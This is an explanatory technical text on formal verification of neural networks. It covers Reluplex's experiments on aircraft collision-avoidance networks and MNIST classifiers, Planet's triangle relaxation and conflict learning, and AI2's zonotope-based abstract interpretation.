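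The comparison has two weaknesses. All eight queries are satisfiable, so it measures how fast the solvers find an example, not how fast they prove that none exists. Gurobi also received a weak encoding of the problem, which represents each ReLU's phase with a 0-or-1 variable and uses a very large constant, M, to switch off the constraints of the other phase. Gurobi begins by letting these variables take fractional values, and with a huge M this leaves the ReLU almost unconstrained. Replacing M with limits calculated separately for each unit would have worked better, so Gurobi could probably have done more than the table suggests.

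### The ten properties

The main experiment covered ten properties that the aircraft networks should have. Some apply to nearly all the networks and some to only one. In the table, "clear" means the clear-of-conflict advisory, and times and splits are totals over the networks in that row.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result | Seconds | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear is at most 1,500 | 41 proved | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
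| 1 | Same | Same | 4 timed out | – | – |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear never has the worst score | 1 proved | 463 | 88,388 |
| 2 | Same | Same | 35 counterexamples | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not clear | 42 proved | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | Not clear | 42 proved | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
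| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear | 1 proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 timed out | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear or weak left | 1 counterexample | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear | 1 proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

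Reluplex ran 171 checks, each testing one property on one network. It proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The checks that finished took a little over ten days of computing in total. Proving property 1 took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes per network, and checking property 6 on its one network took 50 hours.

Much of the variation comes from the size of the input region. Property 4 concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead and on a fixed heading, and each proof took about five minutes and 570 splits. Property 7, the one Reluplex could not settle, allows every direction and heading, any distance up to 60,760 feet and the full range of both speeds. Region size doesn't explain everything, because property 5 also covers a small region near the aircraft and its proof took more than five hours.

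Reluplex avoided most of the possible search. For property 1, the longest chain of nested splits averaged 47. Searching every branch to that depth would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ splits, but Reluplex made about 37,000 per network. The longest chain for any property was 69 splits, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs in each network.

Reluplex found counterexamples to property 2 in 35 of 36 networks. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may continue to do so even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, which means the mistake was in the property.

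Reluplex found a counterexample to property 8 in the network used when the previous advisory was weak left and 100 seconds remained until the loss of vertical separation. For this input, the network produced an advisory other than weak left or clear of conflict, contrary to the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. This confirmed a real fault that simulations had already shown. The plan was to retrain the network.

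### Robustness around single inputs

Katz and colleagues also tested one of the aircraft networks for local robustness at five arbitrary inputs. The table gives the result and the time in seconds for each δ.

| Input | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT, 135 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 57 |
| 2 | UNSAT, 5,880 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 5 |
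| 3 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 1 |
| 4 | SAT, 2 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 1,168 | UNSAT, 656 | UNSAT, 7 |
| 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 6 |

The network is robust at inputs 2, 3 and 5 for every δ in the table. At inputs 1 and 4, the smallest δ that allows the advisory to change is between 0.025 and 0.05. More queries could narrow this range, because a proof for one δ also covers every smaller one.

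Proofs take much longer as the region grows. At input 5, a region ten times as wide took more than 2,000 times as long. The time to find a counterexample is less predictable. At input 4, it was 2 seconds for the largest region and almost 20 minutes for a smaller one. Weng and colleagues say Reluplex can take up to a few hours for a single data point on these networks. The query for input 5 at δ = 0.1 did take four hours, but most of the 25 queries took less than ten minutes.

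*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses practical drawbacks of local robustness. Somebody has to choose the inputs to test and a suitable δ for each, since an input near the border between two advisories can't be expected to tolerate much change.

They therefore define global robustness, which covers a whole region D at once. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂ in D,

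if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ, then every output changes by less than ε.

Under this definition, the label may change between x₁ and x₂, but no score may change by a large amount. Checking this requires two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The input region is also much larger than a small box around one input, so bound tightening fixes fewer ReLUs as active or inactive. For these reasons, Reluplex could prove global robustness only for networks with a few dozen units, compared with several hundred for local robustness.

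As a compromise, Katz and colleagues keep x₁ fixed and still require every score to change by less than ε. This needs only one copy of the network. They tried it on an aircraft network at five inputs with δ = 0.018. At four of the inputs, each check took less than 25 minutes. At the other, proving that no score changes by 0.03 or more took over ten hours on one machine and two and a half hours on five.

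The work divides easily among machines because the negated property is a list of conditions joined by "or", and each machine can take some of them. If one machine finds a counterexample, the others can stop. This probably explains why another check at the same input, which ended in a counterexample, ran almost ten times as fast on five machines. The proofs ran between three and five times as fast.

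### Digit classifiers

The aircraft networks have only five inputs, whereas a network that classifies even small images has hundreds. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) applied Reluplex to a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images with 784 pixels each. The network has 24 units in each hidden layer, fewer than 100 in total, and classifies 97% of images correctly. It has more weights than an aircraft network, about 20,000, but less than a third as many ReLUs. Most of the weights (18,816) connect the pixels to the first hidden layer.

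Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to measure how well attacks and defences work. An attack program finds adversarial examples quickly, but unlike Reluplex, it can't determine whether a smaller change to the image would have been enough. They started from an example found by a strong attack and used Reluplex to check whether another existed at half the distance from the original image. If so, they continued from the new example. If not, they had a proof that the minimum distance was larger, and searched between the two distances. They repeated this until the gap was below 0.001, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

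They took ten images and tried to turn each into the nine other digits, which makes 90 searches. When they measured distance by the maximum norm, 38 searches finished before the time limit. They also tried the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. Reluplex can handle this norm because |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, but it needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, many more than the network contains. Only 6 of the 90 searches finished with the ℓ1 norm.

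The attack performed well. In the searches that finished under the maximum norm, the changes it found were on average within 12% of the smallest possible, although in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the change it found.

The more important result is that adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data, increased the average minimum change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues found this by training a second copy of their network this way and comparing the two on the 35 searches that finished for both. Later attacks had often defeated newly announced defences, so withstanding current attacks was weak evidence that a defence worked. Here the minimum is proven, so no future attack can succeed with a smaller change on these cases.

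In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the defence made the network easier to fool, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases come from ten images and include only those Reluplex could finish, so they may not be typical. The factor of 4.2 is solid for these cases but only weak evidence about larger networks.

The trained copy was also easier to verify. Under the maximum norm, 81 of its 90 searches finished, compared with 38 for the original. The cause remained unknown. Carlini and colleagues counted how many ReLUs change phase between an image and its adversarial example, since fewer changes in the trained copy could have explained this, but they found no significant difference.

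*DeepSafe* (2017) used Reluplex to check groups of similar digits instead of single images. It sorted the 60,000 MNIST training images into clusters and ran Reluplex on the ten densest for up to 12 hours each. For two of the clusters, Reluplex found adversarial examples for every label except the one with the lowest score at the cluster's centre.

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over the image, and pooling layers, which condense the result. The original Reluplex program does not support these layers directly. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) works around this by running the image through them normally and giving Reluplex only the fully connected part that follows. In one test, an image of a 6 kept its label when each extracted feature could change by up to 0.2, but could be labeled a 5 when the limit was 0.3.

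A proof of this kind covers a box of feature values, so it doesn't establish how much the image's pixels can change. A counterexample may not correspond to any image. Xu and colleagues try to construct a matching image by working backwards through the earlier layers, and discard the counterexample if the resulting constraints have no solution. Their rule for reversing a pooling layer can only lower values, so it can't reproduce a counterexample in which a pooled feature has increased. They acknowledge that their method can so far handle only smaller networks, such as one trained on MNIST with more than 4,000 ReLUs. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, have too many ReLUs.

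## How does Planet combine linear approximation with a SAT solver?

Planet's linear programs include an approximation of every ReLU from the start, whereas Reluplex begins without the ReLU constraints and repairs violations as it finds them. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, then chooses phases one at a time, and linear programming rules out choices that cannot lead to a counterexample. Ehlers built Planet on two open-source programs, the SAT solver MiniSat and GLPK, the linear programming library that Reluplex also uses.

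### The triangle relaxation

A ReLU takes an input c between l and u and produces an output d. Only unstable units, those with l < 0 < u, need an approximation, because a unit with a fixed phase is already linear.

The graph of an unstable ReLU is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). Linear constraints can't describe it exactly, because any set of them that allows two points also allows everything on the straight line between those points. The smallest region they can describe that contains the whole graph is the triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Each of its sides gives one constraint:

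d ≥ 0

d ≥ c

d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The first two sides of the triangle follow the two parts of the ReLU. The third is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). This is the triangle relaxation, which *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) and many other papers call the Planet relaxation. It is sound because every true pair of input and output lies in the triangle, so if no point that satisfies the relaxed constraints violates the property, no real input does either.

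Reluplex uses a weaker approximation. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* points out that Reluplex keeps the first two constraints but replaces the third with d ≤ u. For an input between −1 and 1, the resulting region has an area of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the triangle.

The network that computes |x| with two ReLUs shows the benefit. For x between −1 and 1, the two units receive x and −x, so both have l = −1 and u = 1. The upper sides of their triangles are

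d₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2

d₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two upper limits gives y = d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1. Since neither output can be negative, y lies between 0 and 1, which is exactly the network's true range. The triangles give a tighter range than intervals, which gave 0 to 2, because both upper limits depend on x, and when one rises, the other falls. Reluplex had to split on a ReLU to show that y can't reach 1.5, but Planet's first linear program shows this without a split.

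### Where the triangle is loose

The triangle is least accurate at c = 0. The true output there is 0, but the triangle's upper side allows any value up to −lu/(u − l), which is ½ for an input between −1 and 1. Even in the |x| example, the relaxed network can output 1 at x = 0. This does no harm there because the real network also outputs 1 elsewhere in the region.

It does matter for a network whose units should cancel out:

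y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the output between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation narrows this only to between −½ and ½. Because the relaxation treats each ReLU separately, at x = 0 it allows the first unit to output ½ and the second to output 0, although the two units are identical. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that later methods reduce such errors by adding constraints that link several ReLUs.

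A single case split, on whether the first unit is active, removes the error here. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit is also active and y = x − x = 0. If the first unit is inactive, the second is too, and y = 0 − 0 = 0.

### Bounds for every unit

A triangle with bounds l and u has area −lu/2, so halving both bounds cuts the area to a quarter. Planet first computes rough bounds for the whole network with interval arithmetic. It then works layer by layer, solving two linear programs for each unit to bound the smallest and largest input the unit can receive, using the triangles of all earlier layers. The improved bounds give smaller triangles to use for the next layer.

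This can fix phases before the search begins. Suppose a further ReLU receives y − 1.5, where y is the output of the |x| network. Intervals put its input between −1.5 and 0.5, so it looks unstable, but the triangles lower the upper bound to −0.5, so the unit is always inactive.

Sometimes the bounds settle the whole query. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that computes −|x₁ + x₂| for inputs between −2 and 2. The property is that the output stays above −5. Intervals allow −8, but the triangles give a lower bound of −4, so Planet finishes without calling the SAT solver. (They add 5 to the output and print −3 as its refined lower bound. That is the interval bound, which would not prove the property. The triangles give 1.)

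The triangle also appears in the encoding that optimisers such as Gurobi use. There, a variable δ records the phase, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and the upper limits on d are

d ≤ uδ

d ≤ c − l(1 − δ)

Gurobi begins by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1. The first limit rises with δ and the second falls, so the largest possible d is where they meet, at δ = (c − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value of δ into either limit gives the third side of the triangle.

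This explains why Gurobi did badly in the Reluplex comparison, which used one large constant M instead of separate bounds for each unit. With M = 1,000, the triangle runs from −1,000 to 1,000, and at c = 0 it allows outputs up to 500.

### Choosing phases and testing them

The bounds and triangles alone leave many queries unresolved, so Planet searches through the phases for those queries. The SAT solver has a true-or-false variable for the phase of each ReLU. Planet adds c ≥ 0 and d = c to the linear program when the solver makes a unit active, and c ≤ 0 and d = 0 when it makes the unit inactive. Units without a chosen phase keep their triangles. The linear program also contains the input limits and the negated output condition.

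If the linear program for the phases chosen so far has no solution, no counterexample has those phases, whatever the other units do. The SAT solver then adds a clause ruling out that combination and backtracks. If there is a solution, the solver fixes the phase of another unit and continues. A solution found while some units are still approximated by triangles may not match any real computation of the network. Once every phase is fixed, no approximation remains, so a solution is a counterexample and the answer is SAT. If the clauses eventually rule out every combination of phases, the answer is UNSAT.

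Planet has to fix the phase of every ReLU before it can report a counterexample, whereas Reluplex can stop as soon as its current values satisfy all the ReLU constraints. Bunel and colleagues note that Planet has no rule for deciding which ReLUs are most worth splitting on.

### Shorter conflicts

Suppose the SAT solver has chosen phases for 20 ReLU nodes when the linear program becomes infeasible. A clause that forbids this set of choices rules out only about one in a million combinations of those 20 phases. If two of the choices are enough to cause the contradiction, a clause that forbids just those two rules out a quarter of all combinations. The shorter clause also prevents the solver from choosing that pair again elsewhere in the search.

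Planet looks for these smaller conflicts with elastic filtering, a technique from Chinneck and Dravnieks's *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (1991). They developed it to help people find the mistake in a large linear model that had no solution.

Take a network with inputs x and w, and three ReLUs that receive x − 0.2, −x − 0.2 and w. If the solver makes all three active, the constraints are x ≥ 0.2, −x ≥ 0.2 and w ≥ 0. The first two contradict each other. To discover this, the filter lets each constraint stretch by an amount sᵢ:

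x ≥ 0.2 − s₁

−x ≥ 0.2 − s₂

w ≥ −s₃

The filter then minimises s₁ + s₂ + s₃. The smallest possible total is 0.4, and one solution has s₁ = 0.4 and the other two at zero. The filter makes the first constraint strict and solves again. Now s₂ has to be 0.4, so the second constraint becomes strict too. The third attempt has no solution, which shows that the two strict constraints conflict. The constraint on w never needed slack, so it is left out of the clause. The clause added to the SAT solver rules out the first two units both being active.

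The drawback is that each conflict requires solving several linear programs. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by extracting the conflict from the proof that the original linear program has no solution. Such a proof multiplies the constraints by suitable numbers and adds them up to reach a contradiction. In the example, adding x ≥ 0.2 and −x ≥ 0.2 gives 0 ≥ 0.4. The constraint on w isn't used in the sum, so it isn't needed for the conflict.

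PICID combines a modern SAT solver with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. On UNSAT queries, it was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. This speedup reflects the whole new design, and reducing the computation needed for conflicts is only one part of that design.

Some leading tools still use learned conflicts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) turns each conflict into a linear inequality. If z₁ and z₂ are 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the conflict above becomes z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. Unlike a clause, this inequality can tighten the relaxation before either unit's phase is fixed. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2024. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses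 conflicts from one query in later, related queries.

### Phases that follow from other phases

SAT solvers get much of their speed from unit propagation. If a clause requires "p or q" and p is false, q must be true, so the solver sets it without guessing. Planet adds a numerical version of this, in which the phases chosen so far limit the values in the network, and these limits can force other units into one phase.

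The network whose two units cancel out shows why this is useful. Suppose we ask whether y can be −¼ or lower. With no phases fixed, the linear program has a false solution at x = 0, with d₁ = 0 and d₂ = ½. The SAT solver then makes the first unit active, so x is at least 0. The second unit's input is also x, so Planet can infer that this unit is active too. Now d₂ = x and y = 0, and the linear program has no solution. Without this inference, the false solution would remain, because the second unit's old triangle still allows d₂ = ½ at x = 0.

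Planet inferred the second unit's phase from the first's, so the conflict depends on only one choice, and the SAT solver learns a clause that rules out the active phase for the first unit. Because the clause contains only one phase, the first unit must be inactive for the rest of the search. Planet then infers that the second unit is inactive too, and y is again 0. The result is UNSAT after one split, although two units have four combinations of phases.

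Such inferences are especially valuable because, according to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Planet doesn't recompute its linear approximation after each split. A unit whose phase is still undecided keeps its original triangle even when its input range has shrunk.

### Max-pooling

Planet also handles max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs. For a unit with inputs c₁ to cₖ, whose lower bounds are l₁ to lₖ, the relaxation is

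d ≥ cᵢ for every i

d ≤ (c₁ − l₁) + … + (cₖ − lₖ) + max(l₁, …, lₖ)

The upper limit is valid because each bracket is at least 0, and the bracket for the largest input plus the last term is at least that input. The limit is exact when every input equals its lower bound, but it becomes loose when several inputs are well above their lower bounds. For example, if four inputs range from 0 to 1 and all equal ½, the true maximum is ½, but the formula allows values up to 2, which is looser than the simple limit d ≤ 1.

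In the search, a max-pooling unit has one phase for each input that could be the largest. Choosing input 3, for example, adds the constraints that d = c₃ and that c₃ is at least as large as every other input. The unit is then linear, as a ReLU is once its phase is fixed.

Users of the original Reluplex had to rewrite such units as ReLUs. The maximum of two numbers is

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

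and longer lists need one such step for each additional input. A unit with 16 inputs takes 15 steps and therefore at least 15 ReLUs, with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 nominal combinations of phases. Planet's version has 16 phases.

Convolutional layers need no relaxation, because they only compute weighted sums.

### Predicting vehicle collisions

Ehlers tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Six inputs describing the vehicles' paths feed a layer of 40 linear units, followed by max-pooling units, 19 ReLUs and two outputs. The 500 test queries come from binary searches for how far the inputs can move from a training example before the prediction changes. Some of these queries are therefore very close to the border between SAT and UNSAT, where a loose approximation is least useful.

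Ehlers compared Planet with Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices, running both on the same queries with and without Planet's linear constraints. The constraints helped both solvers, and Gurobi with the constraints was often faster than Planet.

That result is stronger evidence for the value of the relaxation than for that of the specialised search, because a general optimiser with decades of development behind it could match Planet once it had a good description of each ReLU. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* found the same benefit on the aircraft networks, where Gurobi was much faster with bounds from Planet's relaxation than with interval bounds. The collision network is an easy test, since most solvers in that later comparison answered all 500 queries within about ten seconds.

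### Recognising digits

The second study used MNIST digits and a much reduced version of LeNet, a standard convolutional classifier. It labels 95.05% of test images correctly.

| Layer | Units | Connections from the previous layer | Phases per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 784 | – | – |
| Convolution | 507 | 8,112 | 1 |
| Max-pooling | 48 | 768 | 16 |
| Hidden layer | 8 | 384 | 2 |
| Output layer | 10 | 80 | 2 |

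Ehlers puts the network's total at 1,341 nodes, although the layers add up to 1,357. Most of these nodes are pixels or plain weighted sums, and only 66 have more than one phase, so the total exaggerates the network's size relative to the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The network also has just over 500 trained weights and biases, compared with 13,305 in an aircraft network, because its convolution reuses three small filters.

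The number of phase combinations is

16⁴⁸ × 2⁸ × 2¹⁰ = 2¹⁹² × 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰

or about 1.6 × 10⁶³. Ehlers gives this formula but prints the result as 2¹⁶², which would be correct if each max-pooling unit had eight inputs instead of 16. Even the corrected number is far below the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of an aircraft network.

One set of queries tested whether noise could make the network classify an image of a 3 as a 4. Pixels at the border stayed fixed, and every other pixel could change by up to a set limit. With a limit of 8%, Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that this was impossible. With a limit of 12%, it had no answer after four hours.

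The proof at 8% covers one image and one wrong label. Proving local robustness would also require ruling out the other eight labels and allowing the border pixels to change.

Planet could not handle the full-sized LeNet. A single linear program for that network took more than 30 minutes to solve, and the search has to solve many of them. Zhou and colleagues still describe this approach as needing too much computation to scale, and most current verifiers compute their bounds with methods that need less.

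## How does AI2 prove robustness without a case-by-case search?

AI2 encloses all the allowed inputs in a geometric shape and pushes that shape through the network one layer at a time. Each new shape contains every value the layer can produce, so the last one contains every possible output. If every point in that last shape meets the condition on the outputs, the property holds. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) took this method from abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s about proving facts about ordinary programs, and its name is short for "Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence".

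### Shapes in place of inputs

An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that a program can store and compute with. For each layer f, AI2 needs a matching operation F that takes a shape and returns a shape. The operation is sound if, for every shape a,

f(x) lies in F(a) for every point x in a.

The shape F(a) may also contain spurious points, which the layer never produces from the inputs in a. These points make the result less precise but not unsound. If every layer's operation is sound and the first shape contains all the allowed inputs, the final shape contains all the real outputs.

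AI2 then intersects the final shape with the negated output condition. If the intersection is empty, the property is proved. Otherwise, as *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) explains, the points in it may include real outputs, which would make the property false, or they may all be spurious. AI2 can't tell which, so it answers either "proved" or "unknown" and never produces a counterexample.

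In the lecture slides *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, Urban (2020) calls a failed check an alarm and gives a small network that causes a false one. The network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its first output should always be larger than its second. Interval arithmetic puts the first output between 0 and 10 and the second between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. But the outputs are exactly 3s + 2 and s − 1, where s is the sum of the inputs, so the first is always larger by at least 3.

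No ReLU in this network is unstable, so a complete verifier would have nothing to split. The intervals still lose precision in the weighted sums, as they did for the |x| network.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

Gehr and colleagues compare three domains on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box containing these points spans 0 to 2 in x₁ and 1 to 3 in x₂.

A zonotope has a centre and a number of error terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The one in the example is

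x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂

x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains such a shape by adding one error term at a time. The centre is (1, 2). Varying ε₂ stretches this point into a horizontal line, and varying ε₃ stretches the line into a square. Varying ε₁, which appears in both coordinates, moves the square along a diagonal. The square sweeps out a hexagon, which is the box with its corners at (0, 3) and (2, 1) cut off.

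A convex polyhedron can have any number of flat sides, as long as it has no dents. The smallest one that contains the four points is the four-sided figure with those points as its corners.

| | Box | Zonotope | Polyhedron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with whole-number coordinates | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Area | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Range of 2x₁ − x₂ | −3 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| Proves 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ −2 | no | yes | yes |

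For the four points themselves, 2x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 2, so the property in the last row is true. The box can't prove it because of its corner at (0, 3), where the sum is −3. For the zonotope, substituting the two formulas gives

2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃

which lies between −2 and 2. Half of the ε₁ term has cancelled, because the same error term appears in x₁ and x₂. A box has no shared terms, so nothing can cancel.

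Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly, and the program only has to multiply and add coefficients. They therefore lose no precision in a network like Urban's, where every ReLU has a fixed phase. Polyhedra are more precise, and the textbook's polyhedron for one ReLU is the same triangle that Planet uses. But finding the range of one coordinate of a polyhedron requires solving a linear program. Gehr and colleagues report no results for polyhedra because AI2 took several days with them even on the smallest networks, which have 60 units.

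### Two ReLUs, step by step

The example continues with a layer of two units:

y₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₂)

The property is that y₂ is at least as large as y₁. AI2 starts from the zonotope above, which already contains many points besides the original four. The weighted sums turn it into a new zonotope:

first unit's input = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃

second unit's input = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃

This step adds no further spurious points.

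The first unit is unstable because its input lies between −2 and 2. AI2 splits the shape at zero into an active part and an inactive part. Neither part is a zonotope, so AI2 encloses each in one by narrowing the range of an error term. For the active part, ε₂ runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. The active part has an area of 3, but the zonotope around it has an area of 4. The extra area is a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 2), where the first coordinate is negative even though the unit is supposed to be active.

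AI2 then applies the ReLU to each part. The active part does not change. In the inactive part, the first coordinate becomes 0, which flattens the shape into a line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3).

AI2 then joins the two parts by enclosing them in a single zonotope. In this example, the line segment already lies inside the active part, so the join adds nothing to it. The second unit's input is between 1 and 3, so it is always active and leaves the shape unchanged.

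In the final shape,

y₂ − y₁ = 2 − ε₂ + ε₃

with ε₂ between 0 and 1 and ε₃ between −1 and 1. The smallest possible value is 0, so AI2 proves the property (a tie counts as a pass here). Yet it can't prove y₁ ≥ 0, which is true of any ReLU output, because the final shape still contains the spurious triangle. Boxes have the opposite problem. They give y₁ between 0 and 3 and y₂ between 1 and 3, which proves that y₁ is never negative but not that y₂ is at least as large. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) reuses this example to introduce a version of the method that works with probabilities.

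AI2 avoids a case-by-case search by joining the parts of each split before it moves on to the next unit in the layer. A layer with n unstable ReLUs therefore takes n splits and n joins and ends with one shape, while a search that kept the parts separate could end with 2ⁿ shapes.

AI2 handles other layers in the same way. It writes a convolution as a large matrix with many repeated entries. For a max-pooling unit, it splits the shape into one part for each input that could be the largest, then joins the parts.

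### Keeping several zonotopes

A join can lose the proof. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₂ + 1)

The network should always choose class B over class A, and B's score exceeds A's by

4.2 − 2h₁ − 0.1h₂.

The property holds, but only narrowly. The smallest true lead is 0.1, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. After AI2 splits on the first unit and joins the parts, the resulting zonotope contains the point h₁ = h₂ = 2, where the lead is 0, so the check fails. If AI2 keeps the two parts as separate zonotopes, neither contains a point that breaks the property, and the proof succeeds.

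AI2 has an option to use a set of up to N zonotopes. Whenever a split pushes the number above N, AI2 joins pairs of zonotopes whose centres are close together until no more than N remain. Two zonotopes are enough to find the exact range of the network that computes |x|, because the positive and negative inputs can stay separate.

If N were large enough, AI2 would never have to join anything and would enumerate every case. The largest N in the published results is 64, which is enough to keep the parts from six successive splits separate. A network of a thousand units can have far more than six unstable ReLUs.

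Sets of zonotopes also don't remove every kind of imprecision. The spurious triangle in the two-unit example comes from the split, so it would remain even without a join. The next version of the tool, which became part of ERAN, replaced this procedure for ReLUs with a faster and more precise one.

### The networks and the brightening test

Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on 20 networks. They trained fully connected networks of seven sizes on each of two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The sizes range from three layers of 20 units to nine layers of 200, which the paper writes as 3×20 and 9×200. They also trained one convolutional network on each collection. The remaining four networks belong to a separate comparison of training methods.

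The paper's best-known figure, 53,000 neurons, comes from the convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The network's layer sizes add up to about that number if the pooling units are included, while the MNIST version has about 14,000. The CIFAR-10 network has only about 113,000 weights and biases because its small filters are reused across the image. The 9×200 network for MNIST has more parameters, about 480,000, but only 1,800 hidden units.

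The property is a form of local robustness in which only bright pixels can change. For a brightening level δ, every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may take any value from its current one up to 1, independently of the others. All other pixels stay fixed. With δ = 0.2, an image with pixel values 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9 gives the region

0.6 × [0.85, 1] × [0.9, 1].

The test used ten images from each collection and six levels of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, which makes 60 properties per network.

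Ten of the 60 properties, those at the smallest level of δ = 0.001, probably needed no verifier. Both collections store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which users normally divide by 255. If Gehr and colleagues did the same, a pixel of at least 0.999 must have the value 255, which is already the maximum, so the region contains only the original image. At δ = 0.005, only pixels with the value 254 can change, and by at most one grey level.

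### What AI2 proved

AI2 finished each check on the MNIST convolutional network within a minute and a half, and on the CIFAR-10 network within an hour. With zonotopes, it proved 80% of the MNIST properties at δ = 0.025 and at δ = 0.045, but with boxes it proved none at either value or any larger one. On both networks, AI2 proved every property at the smallest δ and at least one at the largest.

The difference between domains was smaller on CIFAR-10, and boxes and zonotopes proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ. This may be because some photographs contain few near-white pixels, so even a high δ allows little change.

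The table shows how many of the 60 properties each method proved on the largest fully connected networks, where the paper gives a count.

| Network | Boxes | One zonotope | Up to 64 zonotopes | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×200 | – | – | 57 | 3 |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 11 | 43 | 45 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 9×200 | 25 | 35 | – | – |

On the 9×200 MNIST network, AI2 proved 11 properties using boxes, all at the two smallest levels, so up to ten of those proofs may concern a single unchanged image. Using zonotopes, it proved at least half of the properties at every level.

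The benefit of using 64 zonotopes is less clear. The counts suggest two extra proofs, 45 instead of 43. But Gehr and colleagues state that the larger set proved more properties at each of four brightening levels, which would make at least 47 proofs. Anderson and colleagues later ran their own implementation of AI2 on 602 brightening problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Their figures imply that it solved about 16% more problems with 64 zonotopes than with one.

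### AI2 against Reluplex

Gehr and colleagues gave AI2 and Reluplex one hour for each property on the fully connected MNIST networks. On networks of up to 600 units, Reluplex usually finished within a few minutes, and the two tools proved roughly the same properties. AI2 proved slightly more because Reluplex crashed on some queries. On the larger networks, Reluplex often ran out of time, while AI2 took a few minutes at most and less than ten seconds on average with a single zonotope. Without a time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had proved.

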